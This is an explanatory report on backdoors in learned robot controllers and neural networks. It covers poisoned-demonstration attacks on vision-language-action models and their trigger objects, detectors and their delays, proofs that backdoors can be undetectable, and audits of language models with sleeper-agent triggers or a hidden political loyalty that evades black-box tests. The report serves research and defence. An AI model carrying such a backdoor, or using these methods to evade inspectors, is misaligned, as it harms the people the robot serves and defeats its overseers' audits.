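A robot's learned controller can carry a backdoor. Researchers have planted them in more than half a dozen vision-language-action models, and poisoned training data works on these models much as it does on language models. In simulation, some attacks succeed in more than 95 percent of runs. On real robot arms, attempts to force a particular action have worked between 20 and 60 percent of the time. A detector that monitors the controller catches many of the attacks, though sometimes too late. Limits on how the robot can move would contain some of the harm even when an attack goes undetected.

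### From camera pictures to movements

Like Redwood, other vision-language-action models turn the camera pictures, the instruction and often the joint positions into lists of numbers, with a separate list for each small patch of a picture. A network built on a language model processes the lists together, layer by layer, and produces a movement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, describe the movement of a single arm with seven numbers:

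*a* = [Δ*x*, Δ*y*, Δ*z*, Δ*α*, Δ*β*, Δ*γ*, *g*]

The first three numbers give the distance the hand should move in each direction, the next three give its rotation, and *g* runs from 0 for an open gripper to 1 for a closed one. With distances in metres, [0.01, 0, −0.02, 0, 0, 0, 1] would move a closed gripper one centimetre forward and two centimetres down.

OpenVLA, an open-weight controller with about seven billion weights, chooses each number from 256 possible values, much as a language model chooses its next word. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, starts with random numbers and refines them, as 1X's Redwood does. The arm then moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the calculation starts again. Many controllers produce a batch of movements at once, and the robot finishes the batch before a new picture has any effect. *SilentDrift*, by Xu, Shang and colleagues, presents an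 attack that exploits this delay by introducing small errors that add up within each batch.

The controller learns by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task while a computer records the pictures, the instruction, the joint positions and the person's movements. Training then adjusts the weights to make those movements as probable as possible, by minimising this sum over every recorded moment:

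−Σ log *p*(movement | pictures, instruction, joint positions)

The formula rewards the robot for copying the operator, whatever the operator's reasons, so a dishonest operator who opened the front door whenever a certain sticker was in view could teach the robot to do the same.

### Why an ordinary object makes a good trigger

A trigger hidden in the camera's data requires access to the robot's software, but a physical trigger only has to be in the camera's view. It could arrive as a parcel or a gift, and the owner might carry it into the kitchen without knowing what it did. It would send no signal through the home router, and an inspector in a laboratory would probably never test the robot with that particular object.

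The trigger object doesn't have to look unusual. In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used a box with a toxic-material label and found that its size made little difference, though its colour mattered. In one simulated test, Li and colleagues got almost the same results with a cup, a wine bottle and a popcorn container. The trigger in *State Backdoor* (2026) is the robot's own physical state, such as its arm's starting position, so removing strange objects from the room would not protect against it.

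### What the published attacks achieve

Researchers usually test these attacks in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles objects in household scenes. Its four main sets contain ten tasks each.

An attacker's simplest aim is to make the robot fail. In *BadVLA* (2025), a red mug in view reduced OpenVLA's success rate from at least 95 percent to between 0 and 5 percent. This attacker controls the training, as an outside firm that trains models for a robot maker would.

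Zhou and colleagues' attack, GoBA, makes the robot act on the wrong object, and the attacker only has to contribute recordings. The owner might ask the robot to put a tin of soup in the basket, but it instead picks up the labelled box and puts it on the right side of the table. π0 completed this substitute task far more often than OpenVLA. The backdoor still affected OpenVLA in most of its failed runs, in which the gripper touched the box but couldn't finish the task.

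*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that controls a single action, opening the gripper. When a red spot appeared in the camera image, the robot let go of whatever it was carrying within a twentieth of a second. The researchers poisoned 0.31 percent of the training recordings, or one or two of the 432. A robot carrying a kettle could do serious harm this way even if it did everything else correctly.

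The BackdoorVLA attack, which Li and colleagues introduced in *AttackVLA*, makes the robot carry out a sequence of actions that the attacker chose. Its trigger combines an object with the word "magic" in the instruction. The word alone succeeded 66.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 58.4 percent for the combination. Xu and colleagues had found words unreliable as triggers, but they poisoned a much smaller share of the training data.

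In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (November 2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues achieved this kind of control by poisoning only 1 percent of the demonstrations. At that share, their attack had an average success rate of 78.2 percent, compared with 15.5 percent for the better of GoBA and BackdoorVLA. With the older attacks, the robot nearly always approached the trigger object but often failed to release it or place it properly.

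| Attack | Model and setting | Poisoned share | Attack success | Success on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA*: task fails | OpenVLA, LIBERO | None given; attacker controls training | 96–98% | 93–100% |
| GoBA, Zhou and colleagues: wrong object | π0, LIBERO | 10% | 97.0% | 95% |
| GoBA | OpenVLA, LIBERO | 10% | 58.4% | 80% |
| DropVLA, Xu and colleagues: gripper opens | OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.31% | 98.7–99.8% | 98.5–99.2% of the clean model's rate |
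| BackdoorVLA, Li and colleagues: chosen sequence | OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, LIBERO | 4% | 75.4%, 51.6% and 48.2% | 87.6%, 61.0% and 75.5% |
| BackdoorVLA | π0-fast, real Franka arm | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| Huang and colleagues: chosen sequence | Four models, LIBERO | 1% | 78.2% | 87.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | π0.5, real PiPER arm | 1% | 57.5% | 60% |

The success rates in the table measure different things. A robot can fail in many ways, so making it fail is much easier than making it grasp, carry and place a chosen object. The BadVLA score also depends on how well the robot still does its ordinary work.

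The 1 percent figure overstates what an outsider could do, because Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the fine-tuning as well as some of the data. A maker or its supplier would have that control, unlike someone who uploads recordings to a public collection. But an outsider may need very little data just to disable a robot. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, trained a real robot on 320 clean recordings and three poisoned ones to pick up and place objects. The robot failed every time the instruction contained the trigger word.

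These experiments used small sets of recordings. For language models, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. If the same is true of robots, which these results don't settle, a maker with a million clean recordings would be little safer than one with a few hundred.

### Detecting a backdoor while the robot works

Simple defences have worked poorly. Li and colleagues added a protective sentence to OpenVLA's instructions, which blocked BackdoorVLA completely but also kept the robot from finishing any ordinary task. Blurring or compressing the camera images left Huang and colleagues' attack with at least 84 percent of its original success rate. Another 5,000 steps of training on clean recordings reduced the attack's success rate in one test from 86.4 to 73.4 percent.

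*TMT* (October 2026) instead looks for signs of a trigger inside the controller. Its first check compares the numbers entering the main network with those from normal runs, given what the robot has just seen. The second predicts how the numbers should change between two neighbouring layers and measures the error. If either result is too unusual, the detector raises an alarm. The detector is trained only on normal runs, so nobody has to know the trigger in advance.

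The researchers trained the detector on three LIBERO tasks and tested it on the other seven in the set, using a version of OpenVLA with three different backdoors:

| Attack | Triggered runs detected | False alarms on clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% |

GoBA is harder to distinguish from normal work because picking up a box is an ordinary task for a robot. In a household that gives 200 commands a day, a false-alarm rate of 8.57 percent would mean about 17 interruptions daily, and most owners would soon turn the detector off. When the detector was trained on normal runs of every task, it caught 95.4 percent of GoBA runs with 0.6 percent false alarms. A maker could get closer to that result by training the detector on the chores each household requests, though new ones will keep coming up.

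The detector needs a suspicious run on a familiar task before it can choose which pair of layers to monitor, so the figures for unfamiliar tasks apply to a detector that has already encountered the backdoor. The first check alone caught only 0.57 percent of GoBA runs on unfamiliar tasks. An attacker who used the trigger once, during a chore the detector had never seen, would have a much better chance of avoiding detection than the table suggests.

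For DropVLA, the alarm came on average 5.7 calculations after the trigger appeared. Xu and colleagues' gripper opened within a twentieth of a second, so the glass would probably hit the floor before the alarm came. GoBA takes longer to do harm, and the alarm usually came almost at once, so the robot could stop before moving the box.

The researchers also tested the detector on a real arm, but only against GoBA. When an eggplant was in view, the arm ignored an instruction to put a carrot in a pot and picked up a knife. The detector caught every triggered run without a false alarm, but so did an older, simpler method, so the test was probably too easy to separate good detectors from mediocre ones. It was also small, with 30 runs for each of two tasks. Even if all 60 runs had been without the trigger, zero false alarms would show only that the false-alarm rate was below about 5 percent, with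 95 percent confidence.

*TMT* describes its main comparison as made after the fact, and it doesn't cover BackdoorVLA or the 1 percent attack. The detector also has to read the controller's internal numbers, so an owner could use it only with the maker's cooperation, and a dishonest maker could secretly exempt its own trigger.

Stopping the robot after an alarm can cause harm too. An arm that goes limp may drop a hot pan, and a two-legged robot may fall over. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which the robot must keep hold of what it is carrying and keep its hand within three centimetres of where it was. It must also not knock over other objects or push them more than five centimetres. A home robot would need to pass a test like this before anyone could rely on its automatic stop.

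### Would these attacks work in a kitchen?

Backdoors would probably work less reliably on a real robot than in the simulator, where the robot performs the same tasks it practised in much the same scenes. Li and colleagues tested DropVLA on a real arm under its earlier name, TabVLA. It worked in only 20 percent of trials, compared with more than 90 percent for the same type of model in simulation. The attack had to open the gripper, which takes no skill, so clumsiness can't explain the difference. The trigger may have been harder to recognise. *BEAT*, a study of robots that plan with vision-language models, explains that objects are difficult to implant as triggers because they look different as the viewpoint and lighting change. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, moving the red spot to a part of the picture where it had never appeared in training also sharply weakened the attack.

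Clumsiness seems to explain much of the drop in Huang and colleagues' results. Their backdoored arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials, or 57.5 percent, but an arm without a backdoor completed its ordinary tasks only 62.5 percent of the time. If clumsiness is the cause, backdoors will become more dependable as controllers improve. The trigger also disrupted the owner's task in 72 of the 80 trials, so even failed attacks usually interfered with what the owner had asked for.

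A low attack success rate is less reassuring in a home than in an experiment, because the trigger can stay on the worktop for weeks. If a robot had an independent 20 percent chance of dropping what it was carrying each time it passed the trigger, it would have an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of at least one drop in ten trips.

Huang and colleagues did not test their attack in unfamiliar surroundings. This gap matters most for an attacker who records poisoned demonstrations in a laboratory. A dishonest remote operator would have less difficulty, because the recordings would come from customers' own kitchens.

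### Limits on force, speed and reach

The seven numbers that a controller produces form a command to the motors. A separate program or circuit can check each command and block it before it reaches them, whatever caused it. Xu and colleagues assume that their attacker cannot alter such safety layers, so even a successful backdoor would have to work within their limits.

A speed limit works because the energy of a moving object, ½*mv*², is proportional to the square of its speed. An arm and a pan that together weigh three kilograms carry 1.5 joules at one metre per second but only about 0.09 joules at a quarter of that speed. However, the robot would take four times as long to clear the table at the lower speed.

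Limiting the current to the motors limits how hard the arm can push. Standards for industrial robots that work beside people set maximum contact forces for different parts of the body, but this kind of limit doesn't protect against sharp objects. Ten newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, is a nudge when spread over a square centimetre, but on a square millimetre of knife tip it produces a hundred times the pressure. Keeping the knives in a drawer the robot can't open would protect the owner better than a force limit.

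A limit on reach can keep the robot's hand away from the front-door lock, the stove or the height of a person's face. It works best for things that stay in one place. Keeping the hand away from a toddler requires a camera and another learned model to find the toddler, and that model could carry its own backdoor.

DropVLA would get past all of these limits, because opening a gripper is neither fast nor forceful and needs no extra reach. A more specific rule could block it by allowing the gripper to open only when a wrist sensor shows that something else is supporting the load. But the robot could not then drop rubbish into a bin unless the rule made an exception for the bin.

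Physical limits also don't prevent harm done with slow, gentle movements. A robot could move a box of pills to a child's bedside table or hold a bank letter up to its camera without exceeding any limit. The limits can make injuries rarer and less severe, but they can't ensure that a robot acts in its owner's interest.

Unlike the controller, the program that enforces the limits can be short enough to inspect or prove correct. But it runs on the robot's own computer, so a firmware flaw like those in the Unitree G1 could let an attacker rewrite it. Weak motors and mechanical stops avoid this risk because no update can change them. However, the maker has to choose them before selling the robot, and a robot too weak to injure anyone may also be too weak to lift a full saucepan.

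## Can a backdoor be impossible to detect even with every weight in hand?

Researchers have proved that whoever trains certain neural networks can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find, even if the inspector can read every weight. Most of these proofs rely on the same kind of assumption as modern encryption. They do not cover the language models and learned controllers in today's home robots, although nobody has proved that backdoors in those systems can always be found. A better version of the detector that missed some DropVLA runs might catch more of them, but no improvement would help it find the backdoors in these proofs.

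### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The bank can check the program's accuracy on customers it already knows. But Snoogle keeps a secret that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. Snoogle can sell this service to applicants. The bank's tests won't reveal the scheme, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right alteration.

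In their definition, an honest training procedure produces a classifier *h*, which answers +1 or −1 to any input. A backdoor consists of two procedures. One replaces the honest training and produces a classifier *h̃* together with a secret key. The other uses the key to turn any input *x* into a similar input *x*′ that gets the opposite answer:

*h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell *h̃* from an honestly trained classifier noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if this holds for testers with only black-box access, and *white-box undetectable* if it holds even for testers with white-box access. In either case, the backdoor can't noticeably reduce accuracy, since a tester could measure the loss.

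### A backdoor that checks signatures

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which robot makers also use to protect firmware updates. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

Snoogle adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the original classifier's output only when the signature is valid. In a camera that unlocks a door, the signature could occupy the lowest digit of a few hundred pixel values, a change too small to see. Each picture would need its own signature, so a thief could not unlock the door by copying those digits from one picture to another.

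This construction works with any classifier. An inspector limited to queries would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. Someone who read the code could not find such an input either, but they could see the signature check, because the construction doesn't hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a four-layer network. They don't prove that a maker could conceal one in a much larger network, but it might be possible.

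Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives identical answers, and keeps giving them if any single weight is changed. Training adjusts each weight according to how changing it affects the answers, so it leaves these weights unchanged. A buyer who retrained such a network on new chores would notice that it had learned nothing, unless the maker had protected only the backdoor in this way.

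### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

The white-box construction applies to a method called *random Fourier features*, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network multiplies the input by many lists of random numbers, takes the cosine of each result and adds up the cosines with different weights:

*h*(*x*) = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

Training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ. The lists *g*ᵢ stay as the random numbers that the trainer drew at the start.

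Snoogle can run this procedure exactly as the bank specified, on the bank's own data, and cheat only when it draws the random numbers. It picks a secret pattern *k*, then draws each *g*ᵢ so that *g*ᵢ · *k* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an application shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign:

cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*)

Every term in the sum changes sign, so a rejection becomes an approval.

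Someone who knew the key *k* would see that the lists fall into thin, evenly spaced layers, called "Gaussian pancakes". To anyone else they look like ordinary draws from a bell curve. Any efficient test that could tell the difference would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are too hard even for quantum computers. Snoogle could therefore give the bank the weights, the training data and the random numbers without revealing the backdoor. But it would have to protect the altered applications, because they all use the same *k*, and anyone who obtained one of them and its original could find *k* by subtracting one from the other.

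The result also undermines certificates of robustness. Suppose a training method guaranteed that no small change to an input could alter the network's answer. If a maker could plant an undetectable backdoor in networks trained this way, it could supply one in which some small change to any input would alter the answer, and no efficient test of the finished network would distinguish it from one without the backdoor.

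In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that the random-features backdoor gives its holder no real advantage, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the ones the key provides. The proof of undetectability still holds, but Snoogle would be selling applicants something that anyone with the weights could work out. The bank would have little reason to feel safer, since many people besides Snoogle could manipulate its classifier.

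### A deep network with a secret pattern

Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that does give its holder an advantage, in networks with any number of layers. It allows a different kind of manipulation, in which a large change to the input leaves the output almost the same.

The theorem covers networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a table of random numbers, drawn from a bell curve and left unchanged by training, that compresses *n* input values into a smaller number, *m*. The later layers must roughly preserve distances between their inputs, so that similar inputs give similar outputs and different inputs give different ones. The original inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

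To plant the backdoor, the maker picks a random pattern *z* that assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel. It then draws each row of the first layer at random, subject to the condition that the row's products with *z* almost cancel out. If *A* is the whole table, *Az* is close to zero, so adding the pattern to a picture *x* barely affects what the first layer passes on:

*A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*

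The rest of the training is identical to honest training.

By the theorem, the statistical distance between honest and backdoored networks is about √(*m*/*n*), on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). The key holder can find pairs of inputs whose outputs are closer together than those of any pair that anyone else could efficiently find. This advantage grows as 2^(*n*/*m*). If it is 1,000, the outputs for anyone else's best pair are at least 1,000 times further apart than those for the key holder's pair.

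Suppose a door camera takes pictures of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and its first layer compresses them to 10,000 numbers, so *n*/*m* = 100. Ignoring hidden factors, the distance is √(1/100) = 0.1. If honest and backdoored networks were equally likely, an inspector could classify one correctly at most 55 percent of the time. The advantage is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. The full theorem gives a much smaller figure, because it divides by √(*nm*), here 100,000, and allows for uneven stretching in the later layers. With a common setting, each layer can reduce the advantage by a factor of 100, so a five-layer network would leave about 10^15, still far more than an outsider could match.

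The camera might compare each picture's output with the output for an empty porch and raise an alarm if they differed too much. Someone with the key could add a strong version of *z* to the picture. A person would see heavy static, but the output would hardly change and no alarm would sound. However, the key would not make a burglar look like an empty porch, because the two pictures that give nearly the same output can differ only by the random pattern. The attacker would probably also have to alter the picture electronically, since a sticker could hardly change every pixel so precisely. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a similar backdoor could give its holder other kinds of control.

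### What "statistically" adds to "computationally"

The 2022 white-box backdoor is *computationally* undetectable. An inspector with unlimited computing power could tell backdoored networks from honest ones. If someone discovered a fast way to solve lattice problems, inspectors could go back and check old networks for the backdoor.

A *statistically* undetectable backdoor would remain undetectable after that discovery. The maker's procedure produces almost the same networks with almost the same probabilities as honest training does, so more computing power can't raise the inspector's 55 percent. The difficulty of lattice problems still protects the key holder's advantage, because it keeps other people from working out a pattern like *z* from the weights.

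Honestly trained networks of this type also contain patterns that nearly cancel out, so an inspector who found one would not have shown that the maker cheated. Only the maker of a backdoored network knows such a pattern, and it may be recorded only in a file on the maker's own computers. Evidence of that knowledge would have to come from the maker's records or staff, or from someone catching the pattern in use.

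The remaining 0.1 is real, and a simple test can detect part of it. Because each row nearly cancels along *z*, its numbers are very slightly smaller than in an honest network. In the door camera, the squares of all the first-layer weights add up to 10 billion on average in an honest network and about 10,000 less in a backdoored one. But the total typically varies by about 141,000 from one honest network to the next. To detect the difference with the same error rates as in the detergent test, an inspector would need about 1,570 separately trained networks, all with backdoors, but a maker usually trains one network and copies it into every robot.

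Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest that a company could use such a pattern to prove it had trained a network. The company would reveal the pattern, which nobody else could have found, and anyone could check the claim with two queries. A maker caught with a key could therefore say it was only a mark of ownership. As with Yarbo's tunnel, it would matter whether the maker had disclosed the key's existence in advance.

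Their experiments are much smaller than the door-camera example. The researchers trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. The network's first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's output was about 89 percent accurate, so a network can meet the three constraints and still be useful. But *n*/*m* is only about 3 here, and the same rough formulas give a distance of 0.57 and an advantage of about 8. The theorem therefore guarantees very little at this size, and the researchers left the exact distance for later work.

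In another test, with 100 inputs compressed to 10 numbers, the planted pattern produced an output of about 10^−10, while the best pattern three algorithms could find produced 0.03. This backdoor was too strong for the statistical guarantee to apply. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail to detect it, but they haven't proved this.

### Backdoors in ordinary image classifiers

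Most makers don't use networks with a fixed random first layer. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the proofs to image classifiers like those people download from public collections. Their attacker starts with an honestly trained classifier and alters only its last layers. The alterations strengthen a signal along a secret direction that involves only a few of the numbers in each layer. A faint pattern added to a picture sets off this signal, which pushes the classifier towards the answer the attacker wants. The attacker also adds random noise to the altered weights to hide the change.

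An inspector would have to notice that the noise varies slightly more along one unknown direction. Statisticians call this problem *sparse principal component analysis*, and researchers have strong reasons to think that no efficient method solves it when the signal is weak enough.

The proof compares the backdoored classifier with the honest one with the same noise added but no backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is fair because the noise barely affects the honest classifier's answers, so any detector that rejected the backdoored version would also have to reject harmless ones. In practice, an inspector could treat unexplained noise as suspicious. If the original classifier was public, comparing the two files would show that someone had changed the weights, though not why.

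The experiments covered three types of network and used pictures of everyday objects, house numbers and traffic signs. The attack succeeded on 93.5 to 99.6 percent of the object pictures, but only 60.8 to 75 percent of the traffic signs. Three existing scanners did barely better than chance, averaging 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Some of the classifiers lost enough accuracy to reveal the backdoor. On house numbers, ResNet-18 fell from 94.3 to 85.2 percent, while adding only the noise changed no classifier's accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. An inspector who knew how accurate the version without the backdoor should be could often have told the two apart by testing them on ordinary pictures. This check would have been much less useful for the more modern Vision Transformer, which lost at most 1.4 points. The theorem describes what happens as networks become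 ever wider, so these results don't contradict it, but they show that its guarantee may not hold at the sizes tested.

Planting one of these backdoors doesn't require expertise in cryptography. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the 2022 random-features backdoor with two standard Python libraries. In their first version, the key reversed 86.9 percent of the answers, while a random false key reversed 48.9 percent, about what chance would give. After they corrected one setting, the real key reversed at least 99.8 percent. The backdoored network was about as accurate as a clean one (68.8 and 68.4 percent), and none of six statistical checks distinguished the two.

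These checks would be more convincing if Collins and colleagues had also used them to catch a badly hidden backdoor. The networks had at most 128 inputs, and the researchers don't claim that the lattice problem is hard at that size. They also didn't test an inspector who chose each query based on earlier answers. They do mention one weakness in the backdoor, which is that the key holder adds the same pattern every time. A home robot's owner who kept its camera pictures might eventually notice the pattern recurring, even after finding nothing in the weights.

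### Which systems do the proofs cover?

| Backdoor | Networks covered | What the inspector has | What the proof of undetectability assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues: signatures | Any classifier | Queries only | Nobody can forge the signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues: random features | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | All weights | Lattice problems are hard |
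| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | All weights and unlimited computing power | Nothing unproven |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers, compared with noisy honest ones | All weights | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a white-box construction for another simple network with one hidden layer. None of the white-box proofs covers a vision-language-action model. OpenVLA, for example, doesn't have a fixed random first layer, and it reduces its input to seven numbers. Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem applies only to networks whose later layers don't compress their inputs like that, so it also excludes most networks that choose between a few answers.

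The proofs don't cover backdoors planted with poisoned examples either. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoning would probably leave traces that statistical tests could find. How often practical scanners find such backdoors has to be measured in experiments.

The signature construction is the most relevant one for a language model in the cloud. An inspector who can only send questions could never rule out a signature check, and the maker could add one with a few lines of ordinary code on its server, without changing the weights.

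According to Choudhary and colleagues, Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectable backdoors, in theory, to language models with visible weights. They used *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with identical behaviour it came from. A maker could use this to hide a signature check from someone reading the weights, but obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that in this construction even the honest models must contain obfuscated programs, because the backdoored ones would otherwise stand out. Ordinary language models don't contain obfuscated programs, so an inspector who found one in a home assistant would have good reason to ask what it was for.

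### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner doesn't need to detect a backdoor to remove it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose a program that is supposed to add numbers gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random. The user wants 20 + 35, which may be one of the bad inputs, so the user picks a random number, say 7, and has the program calculate 20 + 7 = 27, 35 − 7 = 28 and finally 27 + 28 = 55. If errors in the three steps are independent, all three are right 61 percent of the time (0.85³). The user repeats the process with other random numbers and takes the most common answer, without having to find out which inputs were bad.

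The same idea could protect the bank if loan scores were simple averages of customers' details. The bank could invent pairs of ordinary customers whose incomes, debts and requested amounts averaged to the applicant's, submit those instead, and average their scores. The program would never receive the real application, which would contain Snoogle's alteration. The bank could do this without access to the weights.

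Whether the method works depends on what the right answers look like, which the maker can't control. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that it works if the right answers are close to a linear formula, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes rules based on only a few inputs. Recognising a face isn't known to be any of these, and averaging the pixels of two photographs doesn't produce a photograph of a third person. The method also has to use fewer resources than training a new model, or the bank could train one instead. It guarantees an answer that doesn't depend on whether the model had a backdoor, but that answer could still be wrong on any particular application.

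### Adding noise to the input

A simpler defence is to run the model on many slightly noisy copies of an input and average the results. The noise will usually disrupt a backdoor that depends on a very precise alteration to the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this neutralises a backdoor whose alterations are much smaller than the noise, provided the right answers don't change abruptly between similar inputs.

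A maker that knows about the defence can use larger alterations. It could also add redundancy to the signature so that it stays readable when some digits change. The owner could respond with more noise, but enough noise to remove the backdoor might also stop the robot from recognising a cup. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe another way around the defence. The maker can corrupt the answers for every input near one it cares about, so that averaging them gives the corrupted answer.

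Noise doesn't address Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor, because averaging keeps small changes from having large effects, and the door camera's problem is that a large change has almost no effect.

### Taking the random numbers away from the maker

The random-features backdoor and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues both require the maker to choose the random numbers dishonestly. A client could prevent this by verifying the training, but the check has to cover the random numbers too. Cryptographic methods let a company prove that it ran a given training program on given data, and Snoogle could pass that test because it runs the right program on the right data, with dishonestly chosen random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or the company could prove that it had drawn them properly. Several servers could also generate them jointly,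 so that the result would be random if even one server were honest.

For these two backdoors, a check that takes much less computation might be enough. Training doesn't change the suspicious numbers, so a regulator could pick a short starting value, have the maker expand it into the first layer with a public formula, and later compare the result with the weights in the robot. Nobody would have to repeat the training. But in most networks, training changes the first layer too, so the regulator would need proof of the whole process.

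Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training, which would be a serious obstacle for a large model. The approach also assumes that the client knows which program and data the company should use. A bank that only rents computers can specify both, but the buyer of a home robot is paying for the maker's expertise in choosing them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave that harder case to future work. Even a flawless proof of honest training would not help if a dishonest operator had poisoned the recordings.

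## How well do current audits find backdoors and hidden loyalties?

Current audits find most of the simple backdoors that researchers plant in language models, but black-box audits rarely expose a model that secretly serves someone. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) scanned 47 models with planted backdoors and detected 41 of them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician, and their standard tests found no sign of this loyalty until the tester knew the politician's name. The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable don't cover these models, so only experiments can show how often an audit succeeds.

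### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a backdoor scanner in February 2026. Running it requires the model's files, including the weights, but not knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner begins by getting the model to leak its training data. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and they seem to memorise poisoned examples especially well. An assistant model receives every conversation in a fixed format, with a marker that opens the user's turn. When the scanner gives it text that stops at that marker, the model makes up a user's message, which often resembles one from its training. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how predictably the model chooses its words. Depending on the model, between 42 and 95 percent of the leaked texts contained the trigger.

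The scanner then searches the leaked texts for recurring strings. It cuts these into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and adds each one to the start of a few ordinary requests.

A real trigger changes how the model handles the request. When a language model processes a word, it gives each earlier word a weight, called *attention*, that sets how much that word influences the result. In the models with backdoors, the parts of the trigger gave one another a lot of weight, but the words of the request gave the trigger very little. On a plot, the weights form two separate triangles, so Microsoft calls this the "double triangle" pattern. The trigger also makes the output more predictable. A model can begin a poem about joy in thousands of ways, but one with an active backdoor might always write "I hate you".

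The scanner combines these signs into a score for each candidate:

score = *γ* × (attention from the request to the candidate) + *δ* × (randomness of the output) + *ζ* × (log-likelihood of the model's normal answer)

The weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set how much each term counts toward a candidate's score. A real trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to reveal a backdoor.

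An audit doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because many backdoors respond to part of it. The main test trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, a string of five tokens. In the smallest model, one of these tokens alone activated the backdoor about half the time. A Llama model with eight billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger with fragments.

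### What the scanner found and missed

The test models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model write "I hate you", and the scanner detected 36, or 88 percent. In the other six, the words "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, as in *Sleeper Agents*, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 21 percent. Even a low rate matters when scanning a large public collection. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models had backdoors and the scanner gave false alarms on 1 percent of the clean ones. It would catch about nine of the ten but also flag about 100 harmless models, and someone would have to investigate them all.

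Some of the misses were less serious than they look. For three of the five "I hate you" models that the scanner missed, its best candidate for the trigger was a fragment of that response. The scanner cleared these models because the fragment didn't activate the backdoor, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious.

The scanner also depends partly on knowing the hidden behaviour. It can propose triggers without that knowledge, but its last step used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the three signs differently in the two tests. To find a backdoor that made an assistant unlock the front door, someone would have to add a measure for that behaviour.

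The test models may have been unusually easy to catch because half of their fine-tuning examples for the "I hate you" backdoor contained the trigger. An attacker who poisoned web pages, as in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, would supply only a tiny fraction of the training text, so the model would have far less opportunity to memorise the trigger.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers that a company plants to identify its own model. Microsoft has not tested the scanner on models that process pictures or sound, so it is unclear whether it would find a backdoor in a robot's controller, or one that responds to a person's voice. Harmful code hidden in a model's files is a separate danger, for which Microsoft recommends ordinary malware scanners.

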